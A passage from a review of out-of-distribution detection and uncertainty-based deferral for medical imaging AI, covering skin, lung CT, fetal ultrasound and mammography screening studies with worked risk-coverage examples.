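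Mahalanobis distance can also fail to detect unfamiliar diseases. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a model to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, then showed it X-rays of patients with fractures. Highest class probability detected the fractures with an AUROC of 0.678, and Mahalanobis distance with 0.580. In a second test with other diseases, Mahalanobis distance did better, but both methods were close to chance. Mahalanobis distance had scored 0.984 when the task was to distinguish images of house numbers from everyday photographs.

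When Berger and colleagues plotted the networks' features, the house numbers formed a separate group, but the fracture X-rays overlapped heavily with those of the two known diseases. A fracture is a small change in an otherwise normal chest X-ray, and a network trained on hearts and lungs is unlikely to represent it.

The best method in their study was ODIN, which computes a score from the model's output after slightly altering the image to increase the model's confidence. The alteration tends to increase confidence more on familiar images than on foreign ones. ODIN reached an AUROC of 0.841 on the fractures and 0.862 in the second test. But in Anthony and Kamnitsas' study, it reached only 0.646 for rulers with ResNet18 and 0.520 with VGG16, even after tuning. A high AUROC on one kind of foreign image is therefore weak evidence that a method will detect another kind.

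Mahalanobis distance did better on tissue slides, where the foreign images came from different scanners, stains or cancer types. Wagner and colleagues tested this on a benchmark from Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025). For moderate changes, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.632, compared with 0.552 for highest class probability. For slides from completely different medical applications, the figures were 0.904 and 0.811.

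### Red ink and black ink

The colour of a mark can determine whether a detection method flags the image. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained skin lesion classifiers on images without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested 40 detection methods on images with ink or charts. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for red ink was 31.5% higher than for black ink. Most other methods also did better when the mark was similar in colour to the lesions. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

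This is the opposite of what one would expect, because black ink looks less like a skin lesion than red ink does. A possible reason is that Mahalanobis distance divides each squared difference by the variance in the training images, so a difference of 4 adds 16 to the squared distance if the variance is 1, but only about 1.8 if the variance is 9. Anthony and colleagues found that the features most sensitive to the colour of a mark tended to have high variance. A large change in colour may therefore add little to the distance.

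Only 22 images had red ink alone, so the ink result could partly reflect peculiarities of those images. Two further experiments make that unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the first, the team changed only the colour of the charts by computer and found a similar effect. In the second, they trained some models to detect enlarged hearts on normal X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and others on X-rays edited to make the heart dark. Models trained on bright hearts were better at detecting bright squares added to an image, and models trained on dark hearts were better at detecting dark squares.

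The inks that are harder to detect, purple and black, are also the common ones. The collection had 1,481 images with purple ink alone and 839 with black. The classifier's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink than on unmarked images, and 9 points lower on those with black. An input trigger ought to flag these images.

The AUROC of feature-based methods fell by an average of 0.071 when the colour of the mark was unlike that of the lesions, compared with 0.015 for confidence-based methods. The smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that output triggers are better, because the AUROC of a score that detects few marks of any colour can't fall much.

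The choice of layer affects detection at least as much as the colour of the ink. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance varied greatly between layers, and that on some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. Anthony and Kamnitsas had already shown in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* that the best layer for one kind of mark can be the worst for another. The 2026 study used the best layer for each kind of mark, so a hospital using one fixed layer would probably get weaker results.

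Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies. Randomly varying the colours during training helped some methods and harmed others, and the strong version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Removing the five directions in feature space that were most sensitive to the colour of a mark worked better. They found these directions using colour charts, but removing the directions also narrowed the gap between colours for ink. This remedy may therefore also work on some marks that developers haven't seen, although they still need examples of foreign marks in several colours to find the directions.

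## Foreign scans and wrong answers in lung CT and fetal ultrasound

In the skin and breast experiments, feature distance found foreign marks but was poor at finding wrong answers. It did better in a study of COVID-19 in lung CT, where it flagged every badly outlined scan from two outside collections. In fetal ultrasound, however, the score that best recognised images from other equipment was a worse guide to abstaining than a score that recognised them less well. Much of the difference is due to how often a model fails on foreign scans.

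### When an outline counts as wrong

A classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a segmentation model labels every voxel (a 3D pixel) as lesion or not. An average lung CT in the COVID-19 study has about 18 million voxels. The resulting outline is rarely perfect or completely wrong, so researchers grade it, usually with the Dice score. The score is twice the volume shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. If the expert marks 100 ml of lesion, the model marks 80 ml and they share 60 ml, the Dice score is 120/180, or 0.67.

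In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) classed outlines with a Dice score below 0.6 as low quality, because such outlines misrepresent how far the infection has spread. A silent failure is a scan that the system accepts even though its outline scores below 0.6. Even a trained radiologist may not notice these failures immediately, because COVID-19 lesions are often scattered through the lungs and a few extra patches in the outline look plausible.

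In segmentation, an output trigger also has to combine millions of voxel confidences into one number for the scan. González and colleagues averaged them. Suppose lesions fill 1% of a scan and the model's confidence is 0.999 everywhere else. If its confidence inside the lesions falls from 0.99 to 0.7, the average falls only from 0.999 to 0.996, because nearly all the voxels are healthy tissue or the air around the patient.

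### One distance per patch

The lesion model was an nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network that configures itself to the training data. The researchers used 199 scans from several centres and countries, released by a public challenge. They trained the model on 160 and kept the other 39 as familiar test scans.

A whole CT is too large for the network to process at once, so it works through the scan in overlapping blocks, or patches, of 256 × 256 × 28 voxels. González and colleagues computed the distance in the same way:

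1. For each patch, they took the features from the middle of the network, where it has compressed the image most, and averaged neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 numbers remained.
2. They measured the Mahalanobis distance of these numbers from those of all the training patches. There was one average for all patches, because a patch has no single diagnosis to sort it by.
3. They assigned the patch's distance to every voxel in it, with more weight at the centre, and combined the overlapping patches into a map of the whole scan.
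4. They averaged the map to get one score, and flagged a scan if its score was higher than those of 95% of the training scans.

The method requires no change to the trained model. But averaging again makes the score less sensitive, since one strange patch among many ordinary ones barely changes it. The choice of layer also mattered, as the AUROC for detecting foreign scans was 0.96 in the middle of the network but 0.50, no better than chance, in the last layers. Early layers had worked best for detecting rulers on skin images.

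### Which scans the distance caught

For each test, the table compares feature distance with the best of six output-based scores. Two of the six compare repeated predictions, one with random parts of the network switched off and the other with the scan flipped in different directions.

| Foreign scans | AUROC, feature distance | AUROC, best output-based score | Foreign scans flagged by distance |
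|---|---|---|---|
| 70 lung CTs from two other public collections | 0.96 | 0.75 | 96% |
| Familiar scans with added artefacts | 0.83 | 0.63 | 55% |
| Familiar scans stretched, rotated or shifted | 0.89 | 0.76 | 76% |
| 50 in-house patients with COVID-19 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 86% |
| 50 in-house patients, nearly all with other lung conditions | 0.92 | 0.95 | 82% |
| CTs taken to examine the spleen | 0.96 | 0.95 | 93% |
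| CTs taken to examine the colon | 0.98 | 0.95 | 100% |

In the first test, distance flagged all but 3 of the 70 foreign scans, and the 3 it accepted had good outlines. The output-based scores each accepted at least 77% of the foreign scans, including many with bad outlines. For this model and these two collections, an input trigger prevented silent failures that the output triggers missed.

The link between distance and quality was much weaker than this suggests. Many of the scans flagged for exceeding the distance threshold had good outlines. In one, the model found every lesion and added only a tiny extra region. Distance also missed familiar scans with bad outlines, where the lesions were small or unlike those in the training data.

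When scans were altered artificially, stronger changes increased the distance and lowered the quality of the outlines. The in-house patients showed no such pattern. The model's outlines were much worse for patients with other conditions than for those with COVID-19, yet distance flagged slightly fewer of the former. Distance could be used to detect that the scans came from elsewhere, but not to predict which ones the model would get wrong.

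An earlier version of the method deferred most scans. Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently*, tested it on 35 familiar and 120 foreign scans. Their error rates imply that it accepted 31 of the familiar scans and 6 of the foreign ones, or 24% of the total. The accepted scans had an average Dice score of 0.74, compared with 0.61 for the 51 scans accepted by the best output-based score. A provenance rule that accepted only the challenge data (the 35 familiar scans) would have made almost the same selection.

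Distance isn't always this good even at recognising foreign scans. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) tried several detectors on other 3D segmentation tests and judged every one unacceptable. The best detector had an average false positive rate of 31% at a 95% true positive rate.

### The same data, scored by errors

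In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) retested the distance method on the same lung data and on scans of the brain, heart, prostate and kidney. It ranked first on most datasets at recognising foreign scans but was not among the best methods at finding bad outlines.

The best method for finding bad outlines was an output trigger. Zenk and colleagues trained five networks on the same task, calculated the Dice score between each pair of outlines and averaged the ten results. If the networks draw similar outlines, the average is high and the system accepts the scan. The Dice score ignores the healthy tissue that all the networks leave unmarked, so this method avoids averaging over millions of easy voxels. On the lung and kidney data, the method lowered the average error of accepted scans by more than 0.1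 on the Dice scale, compared with averaging one network's uncertainty over all voxels.

In the first lung study, distance probably outperformed the output triggers partly because those triggers were weak. The comparison did not include a group of separately trained networks, and it averaged every score over the whole scan.

Agreement between networks can also fail. In one kidney scan, all five marked the same wrong region, so their average agreement was high and the error went undetected. Some of the low Dice scores on the lung data may reflect differences in how experts outline lesions. Zenk and colleagues suspect that one of the two outside collections used a slightly different outlining style, because the model found most of the lesions there but still scored badly. When they graded outlines by the distance between their surfaces instead of by overlap, feature distance ranked first in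 some of the lung tests.

### A detector for scans without lung cancer

Feature distance treats every departure from the training data alike. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) presents RF-Deep, which uses examples to learn which departures matter. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan developed it for a model that outlines lung tumours. They wanted to catch scans sent to the model by mistake, such as abdominal CTs, and chest diseases that resemble a tumour.

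The segmentation model outlines anything it classifies as a tumour. RF-Deep then cuts out four cubes, each 12.8 cm on a side, around each outline and collects the features that the segmentation model computed for them. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, uses these features to estimate whether the scan is foreign. It can learn to do this from as few as 20 lung cancer scans and 20 foreign ones.

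RF-Deep's AUROC was 0.96 for patients with a blood clot in the lung and 0.93 for patients who had tested negative for COVID-19. Mahalanobis distance on features from the same model reached 0.87 and 0.85, about the same as an output trigger's 0.89 and 0.87. All three methods did better on scans of kidney cancer and of healthy abdomens, with AUROCs of at least 0.95 for the output trigger and at least 0.99 for the other two. RF-Deep also reached 0.95 on COVID-19 patients and 0.97 on breast cancer patients, though its training had included neither group.

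Small outlines were a weak point. When not tailored to one kind of foreign scan, the system missed 69% of the blood-clot scans in which the region outlined as tumour was smaller than about 4 ml. A separate forest trained specifically on blood clots missed 6%.

A detector like this could learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested for this by leaving one group of lung cancer scans out of the detector's training and counting how many of those scans it then flagged as foreign. They did the same for reconstruction kernels, the filters that turn raw CT measurements into an image and determine how sharp or smooth it looks. Each single forest in the table was trained on one kind of foreign scan, and the ensemble averages the forests' predictions.

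| Lung cancer scans left out of training | Called foreign by single forests | Called foreign by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| GE scanners | 9% | 1% |
| Siemens scanners | 10% | 3% |
| With contrast dye | 9% | 1% |
| Without contrast dye | 15% | 8% |
| Kernels: GE "standard" and "bone", Siemens below B40 | 44% | 43% |
| Kernels: GE "bone plus", Siemens B40 to B49 | 4% | 1% |
| Kernels: GE "lung", Siemens B50 and above | 4% | 1% |

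RF-Deep accepted most scans from an unfamiliar make of scanner, which a provenance rule would have rejected. But it flagged as foreign more than 40% of the scans made with one group of kernels, although the segmentation model was about as accurate on them as on the rest. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan think other features of those scans, correlated with the kernel, caused the false alarms. The 95% interval for the ensemble's figure is wide, from 15% to 71%. Whatever the cause, a hospital that uses these kernels could lose nearly half of the AI's useful answers unless the detector is trained on some of the hospital's scans.

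Flagging the foreign scans in this study does less harm, because none of them showed lung cancer and any tumour the model outlined was a mistake. The model was correct only when it outlined nothing, which happened in 10% of the blood-clot scans and about a third of those in the other three groups. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tried a rule that flags every empty result as foreign. It improved detection of the two chest groups, but it also sent scans to people when the model had correctly found no tumour.

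### Recognising the ultrasound machine

During a fetal ultrasound, the operator looks for standard planes, which are fixed cross-sections of the abdomen, brain, thigh bone and chest. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that identify the plane and asked whether the system should estimate its uncertainty using that classifier or one trained for a different task.

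They used 8,963 images and trained networks for four tasks. One task was to identify the plane. The other three were to predict information from the image header: which of three GE scanners made the image, the type of ultrasound image, and the mother's weight group. For each task they tried eight ways of measuring uncertainty and repeated the training five times with each, making 160 classifiers.

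The foreign images showed the same four planes and came from two collections. One was from another site with similarly advanced scanners, and the other was from African clinics with simpler machines and had lower image quality. The plane classifiers were less accurate on the first collection than on familiar images, and least accurate on the second.

For almost every measure of uncertainty, the scanner classifiers were best at recognising both collections as foreign. To tell three machines apart, a network has to learn the fine texture and noise of their images, which also change when an image comes from a fourth machine. A plane classifier has to ignore such details to recognise a brain on any machine. It was better at recognising images of other body parts from the original hospital, because these differ in the anatomy it had learned.

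Wong and colleagues then used each score to decide when the plane classifier should abstain. They deferred the images with the highest uncertainty, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged that accuracy over all levels of coverage. The order of the scores reversed, with the plane classifier's own uncertainty generally giving better accuracy than the scanner classifier's on both foreign collections.

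The scanner classifier can be very uncertain about an image from a machine that was not in its training data, even when the plane is obvious. It can also be confident about an image from a familiar machine when the operator has captured a blurred view halfway between two planes. Its uncertainty is therefore a poor predictor of which images are hard for the plane classifier.

The better scores all came from the network doing the clinical task. This doesn't simply show that output triggers work better than input triggers, because two of the eight measures were closely related to feature distance. They were based on how densely the training images fill the feature space around a new image.

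### How often the model fails on foreign scans

The same detector can be useful in one hospital and wasteful in another. Suppose an AI reads 50 familiar scans, 5 of them incorrectly, and 50 foreign ones. A perfect detector flags all the foreign scans and no others, so its AUROC for OOD detection is 1.

| | Foreign scans usually break the model | Foreign scans rarely break the model |
|---|---|---|
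| Errors on the 50 foreign scans | 40 | 8 |
| Error rate if the AI answers everything | 45% | 13% |
| Error rate after deferring the foreign scans | 10% | 10% |
| Correct answers lost | 10 | 42 |
| Deferred scans per error caught | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| The detector's AUROC for finding errors | 0.85 | 0.57 |

In both hospitals, the AI's error rate on the scans it still reads is 10%, the same as on familiar scans. In the first, the AI would have gotten most of the scans the detector removes wrong. In the second, people read 50 deferred scans to catch 8 errors, while deferring 50 scans at random would have caught between 6 and 7.

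The case of the lung CTs from outside collections resembled the first hospital's, because the model often outlined those scans badly. The case of the fetal images was closer to the second hospital's. Accuracy fell, but as Wong and colleagues point out, the classifier does not necessarily get an image wrong because it comes from a different dataset.

A hospital has to measure the AI's error rate on the new scans, because the detector can't distinguish scans that are merely foreign from scans the AI gets wrong. This again requires a local test with known answers. For lung CT, someone has to outline the lesions by hand in enough scans to make the comparison.

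An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can also miss a shift that makes the model less accurate. *CURE-OOD* (2026) reports that changes in CT scanner settings notably worsened predictions of how long cancer patients would survive, and that common OOD detectors could fail to identify the affected scans.

### Is OOD detection the wrong target?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor exists to stop wrong answers, so researchers should test whether it catches them. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and want a monitor to reject any input outside that scope, whether familiar or foreign.

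They also argue that "foreign" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of everyday photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Any cutoff between familiar and foreign images would be arbitrary, and one at the first step would reject images that the model classifies correctly 80% of the time.

They also used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector in 54 combinations of foreign images and networks. When the foreign images showed objects the network had no label for, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. When the foreign images were blurred, brightened or otherwise altered pictures of known objects, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. The best methods for OOD detection were not reliably the best at finding errors, which agrees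 with what Zenk and colleagues found in medical scans.

Jaeger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with photographs and tissue slides. The highest class probability, or its average over several runs with dropout, was the best or nearly the best score on familiar images, corrupted images and new subtypes of known classes. Methods designed for OOD detection performed best only when the images came from an entirely different setting, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

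Detecting a change in an image can also conflict with staying accurate despite it. Developers design networks to give the same answer when an image is shifted, noisy or from another machine, so a good network's predictions should reveal little about such changes. Li and colleagues trained one network to be uncertain on outside images, a common way to improve detection, and its accuracy on altered images fell by more than 10%. RF-Deep avoids this loss because it learns from outside examples without changing the segmentation model.

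The criticism is right about how to judge a trigger that refers individual cases, but it is a weaker argument against using input triggers at all. Guérin and colleagues accept that rejecting an image that shows something the model has no label for has no downside.

Testing a trigger against the AI's errors also requires knowing which answers are wrong. Guérin and colleagues consider this easy because researchers have labelled datasets, but a hospital that has just bought a scanner has no labelled images from it. The hospital knows immediately that the scanner is new, but may take months to find out whether the AI fails on its scans. Deferring those scans in the meantime is reasonable even if most of the answers would have been right, as long as the hospital tests the AI on them and stops deferring them if it passes.

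According to Wong and colleagues, a system needs good OOD detection if it monitors incoming images for changes so that staff know when to retrain the model, and good error detection if it decides which patients' images go to a clinician. For 3D scans, *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2023) proposes judging detectors by the expected drop in segmentation quality, which removes the need to define a boundary between familiar and foreign scans.

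One rule can also serve both aims. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) describes a system that abstains on both foreign cases and hard familiar ones, as the two gates for skin images do, and has a setting for how much each matters. A hospital could give foreignness a high weight while a scanner is untested, then lower it once a local test shows the AI reads that scanner's images well.

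## Deferring the cases a model is unsure of

The best evidence for deferring cases when a model is unsure of its output comes from breast screening, where radiologists read large numbers of mammograms, nearly all of them normal. If radiologists can tell from an AI's confidence which mammograms it reads reliably, they only need to read the others.

### Two thresholds in Dutch screening

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center published in *Radiology*. They ran an AI on 41,469 stored mammograms from 15,522 women, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018 for the Dutch screening programme. Two radiologists had already read each mammogram. Screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34 were interval cancers.

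The AI finds suspicious regions, estimates the probability that each is malignant and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100. It also reports how uncertain it is. According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, the team tried eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, the entropy in bits is

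H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.47 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.14 when p is 0.02 or 0.98. A region therefore counts as certain whether it is almost surely harmless or almost surely malignant. In the pilot study *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024) obtained the mean by running the network repeatedly with random layers skipped.

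The rule has one threshold for uncertainty and one for the score. If the uncertainty is above its threshold, two radiologists read the mammogram, whatever its score. If not, the AI decides alone, recalling the woman if the score is above its threshold and otherwise dismissing the mammogram as normal. The researchers chose both thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. They wanted to send as few mammograms as possible to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women.

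| | Two radiologists read everything | AI decides when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.7 |

If the AI had decided every case, keeping cancer detection at a comparable level would have required 52.8 recalls per 1,000, more than twice as many. The AI's AUROC for cancer was 0.96 on the mammograms it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. The certain group had 9.8 cancers per 1,000, compared with 8.6 in the uncertain group, so it wasn't simply the healthy women. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result.

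Three of the cancers show how the rule works. Two had scores of 40 and 44, too low for a recall, but the rule would have referred them to the radiologists because their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98. The radiologists had found both. The third had a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain, so the AI would have dismissed it. It was the only screen-detected cancer that the rule missed. It was non-invasive, and one of the two original radiologists had also read that breast as normal.

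These examples put the uncertainty threshold somewhere between 0.57 and 0.86. This means the AI dismissed a mammogram on its own only if the most suspicious region's chance of malignancy was below a limit somewhere between 13% and 28%.

The researchers also tested a rule that ignored uncertainty and dismissed only the mammograms with the lowest scores. Under this rule, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of mammograms to match double reading. The gap between 91.1% and 61.9% probably overstates the value of measuring uncertainty, because the simpler rule also never lets the AI recall anyone. The AI therefore can't offset the cancers it dismisses by finding ones that both radiologists overlooked.

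Women may find it hard to accept being recalled by the AI alone, since most prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Under the rule with two thresholds, the AI would have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom suggested that radiologists could also check these recalls. This would add only about 4.5 mammograms per 1,000 to their reading, raising the share that humans read from 61.9% to about 62.4%.

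The study was retrospective, and all the images came from one screening unit with Hologic-Lorad Selenia machines. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in other countries, since in the United States, for example, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. A new make of scanner could be a bigger problem, because if this AI gave low scores to cancers on Philips images, as the AI in St. Gallen did, it would classify some of them as certain normals and no radiologist would see them.

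### Normal tags and a safety net in Germany

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a similar idea in practice. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 461,818 women were screened at 12 German sites that had Vara MG, a commercial AI. The sites used machines from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

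This AI has no separate measure of uncertainty. It gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1 and treats scores near either end as confident. It tagged the 56.7% with the lowest scores as normal. The 1.5% with the highest scores went into a "safety net", which alerts the radiologist after they judge such a mammogram unsuspicious. The AI abstained on the remaining 42%. Radiologists still read every mammogram, so they read these without the AI's advice.

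The approach began with a retrospective study of 1,193,197 German mammograms, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. The AI alone did worse than the radiologists. But when it decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologists, the combination was more sensitive and more specific than either alone.

In the nationwide study, radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with the AI. The safety net changed the radiologists' assessment of 1,077 mammograms, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

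Some radiologists read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this by weighting cases according to who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

Of the 262,055 mammograms with a normal tag, 45 showed a cancer that radiologists found, or about 1 in 5,800. This rate of silent failure is low, but it excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with a normal tag and 30 seconds on those where the AI gave no opinion. In the group with AI support, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged mammograms, compared with 0.23 in the group without it. These rates are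 based on 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference.

The reading times also suggest that the Dutch rule would save less than 38% of radiologists' time. It removes 38% of the mammograms, but the remaining ones are likely to take longer to read. The Dutch study didn't measure reading time.

Eisemann and colleagues then simulated a programme that dismissed, unread, every mammogram the AI tagged as normal. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer mammograms, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Most of that increase presumably comes from the safety net, because dismissing mammograms can't detect any cancers.

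A Spanish team prospectively tested a screening approach on 31,301 women in which AI dismissed low-risk mammograms without human reading and radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For programmes that want a guarantee before dismissing mammograms unread, *TRUST* (2026) proposes a method that puts a statistical limit on the cancer rate among them.

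In Germany, the developer had set the thresholds using earlier German mammograms, aiming to tag 60% as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. The actual shares were close, at 56.7% and 1.5%. But these are averages over machines from five manufacturers, so one machine could have given unusually low scores without noticeably changing them. The developer also monitored the AI's output during the study and updated its models three times.

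### Disagreement between networks on CT and MRI

Uncertainty also identified likely errors in three other cancer tasks. In *Prediction Variability to Identify Reduced AI Performance in Cancer Diagnosis*, Alves, Bosma and colleagues (2023) studied existing AI systems for pancreatic cancer on CT, prostate cancer on MRI and lung nodules on low-dose CT. For each task, they measured how much predictions for the same case varied across a group of networks, and classed cases with little variation as certain.

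When the certain group contained 80% of the cases, the AI's accuracy there was 21 to 29 percentage points higher than in the uncertain group. For lung nodules, the team also compared the AI with 11 clinicians:

| Accuracy on lung nodules | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| AI certain | 80% | 78% |
| AI uncertain | 50% | 68% |

The clinicians were also less accurate on the uncertain nodules, but their accuracy dropped much less than the AI's, which makes deferral worthwhile. If 80% of the nodules are in the certain group, the AI alone is correct for about 74% of all nodules and the clinicians alone for about 76%. If the AI handles the certain group and the clinicians handle the rest, accuracy rises to nearly 78% and the clinicians read only a fifth of the cases. The gain in accuracy is small, and the estimate is imprecise, with 838 test images across all three tasks.

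*Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* compares the variation between networks' predictions with a simpler measure of uncertainty, the distance of the average prediction from 0.5. The two measures can give opposite results. If five networks all give a patient a 0.5 probability of cancer, the first measure rates the case as certain because the predictions don't vary, while the second rates it as completely uncertain.

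Suppose the five networks give another patient probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1. The standard deviation is about 0.12, so by that measure this case is less certain than the coin toss. But the average is 0.88, and every network favours cancer. A hospital that defers cases based on variation alone would send this patient to a radiologist before the first.

### Risk and coverage in ten cases

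Most of these results describe an AI at one or two thresholds, whereas a risk-coverage curve shows its error rate at every possible threshold. To draw the curve, researchers rank the AI's answers from most to least confident. They then calculate the error rate for the top answer, the top two, and so on until they have included every case.

Suppose an AI reads ten chest X-rays from an old scanner and ten from a new one. On the old scanner, the answers ranked fifth and tenth in confidence are wrong. On the new one, the fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth are wrong.

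| Answers kept | Old scanner: errors | Old scanner: selective risk | New scanner: errors | New scanner: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20.0% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 2 | 33.3% |
| 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 11.1% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 20.0% | 4 | 40.0% |
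| **Average (AURC)** | | **9.5%** | | **21.8%** |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks, so lower is better. A hospital that accepts a selective risk of up to 15% could keep nine answers and defer one on the old scanner, but could keep only three on the new scanner.

The AURC more than doubles on the new scanner because the classifier makes four errors instead of two. The confidence score still ranks right answers above wrong ones just as well as before. On the old scanner, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of the 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. On the new scanner, it does in 18 of 24 pairs, so the AUROC for finding errors is 0.75 on both.

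Bernhardt and colleagues avoid AURC for this reason, since they want to know which score best finds a given model's errors. Bungert and colleagues use it because it measures the performance of the classifier and the score together. AURC is therefore more useful to a hospital choosing between whole products, while AUROC is better suited to choosing a confidence score for an AI the hospital already owns. In either case, the hospital still needs to look at the curve itself, because both metrics include thresholds that no hospital would choose, such as one that defers nine cases in ten.

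### Confidence on shifted images

Bungert and colleagues measured the AURC on four kinds of medical image, with no shift and under several kinds of shift. The figures below are percentages, computed with the highest class probability as the confidence score.

| | No shift | Corrupted images | Acquisition shift | Unseen forms of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
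| Skin lesions | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.69 | 8.18 | not tested | 12.1 |

The chest X-ray experiment pooled three public collections and kept one out of the training data to act as the new site. The AURC rose by about half. On skin lesions, a new clinical site made far less difference than the unseen lesion types.

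The AURC of 49.3% depends on both the classifier's overall error rate, r, and how well the score ranks its answers. If the score ranks them no better than chance, the selective risk is about the same at every level of coverage, so the AURC equals r. If the score is perfect, all the errors come last in the ranking, and the AURC falls to r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). An AURC of 49.3% can therefore come from a classifier that gets 49% of lesions wrong with a score no better than chance, or from one that gets 81% wrong with a perfect score.

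The classifier therefore got about half or more of the unseen lesion types wrong, unless its confidence score ranked answers worse than chance. A better score could have caught more of these errors, but the classifier would still have had few correct answers to offer.

The images suggest why the classifier could be confident in its errors. The benign lesions missing from training tend to have rough skin and irregular shapes, which were signs of malignancy in the training data, so the classifier sees them as typical malignant lesions. Similarly, some malignant lesions from a new site were small, bright and round, like the benign ones in training.

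A shift in the data can also lower a model's confidence. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained groups of five networks to judge whether a thyroid nodule needs a needle biopsy. Their system defers to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if the predicted probability of cancer is intermediate. On images from the same collection as the training data, it deferred 31% of cases and advised against a biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 malignant nodules.

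The team then applied the system, with the same thresholds, to 614 images from another collection. The AUROC for cancer fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the share of deferred images rose to 83.7%. At that rate the AI is of little use, but the problem is obvious within days, unlike a confident error on an unseen skin lesion. The two collections also differed in the share of malignant nodules and how the researchers cropped the images, so the new equipment may not be the main cause.

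### Elaborate scores and the simple one

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the highest class probability, but none that Bernhardt and colleagues tested was consistently better. Their datasets covered tissue slides, kidney cells, CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The result held when they repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs. On every dataset, scores could find errors with an AUROC above 0.75.

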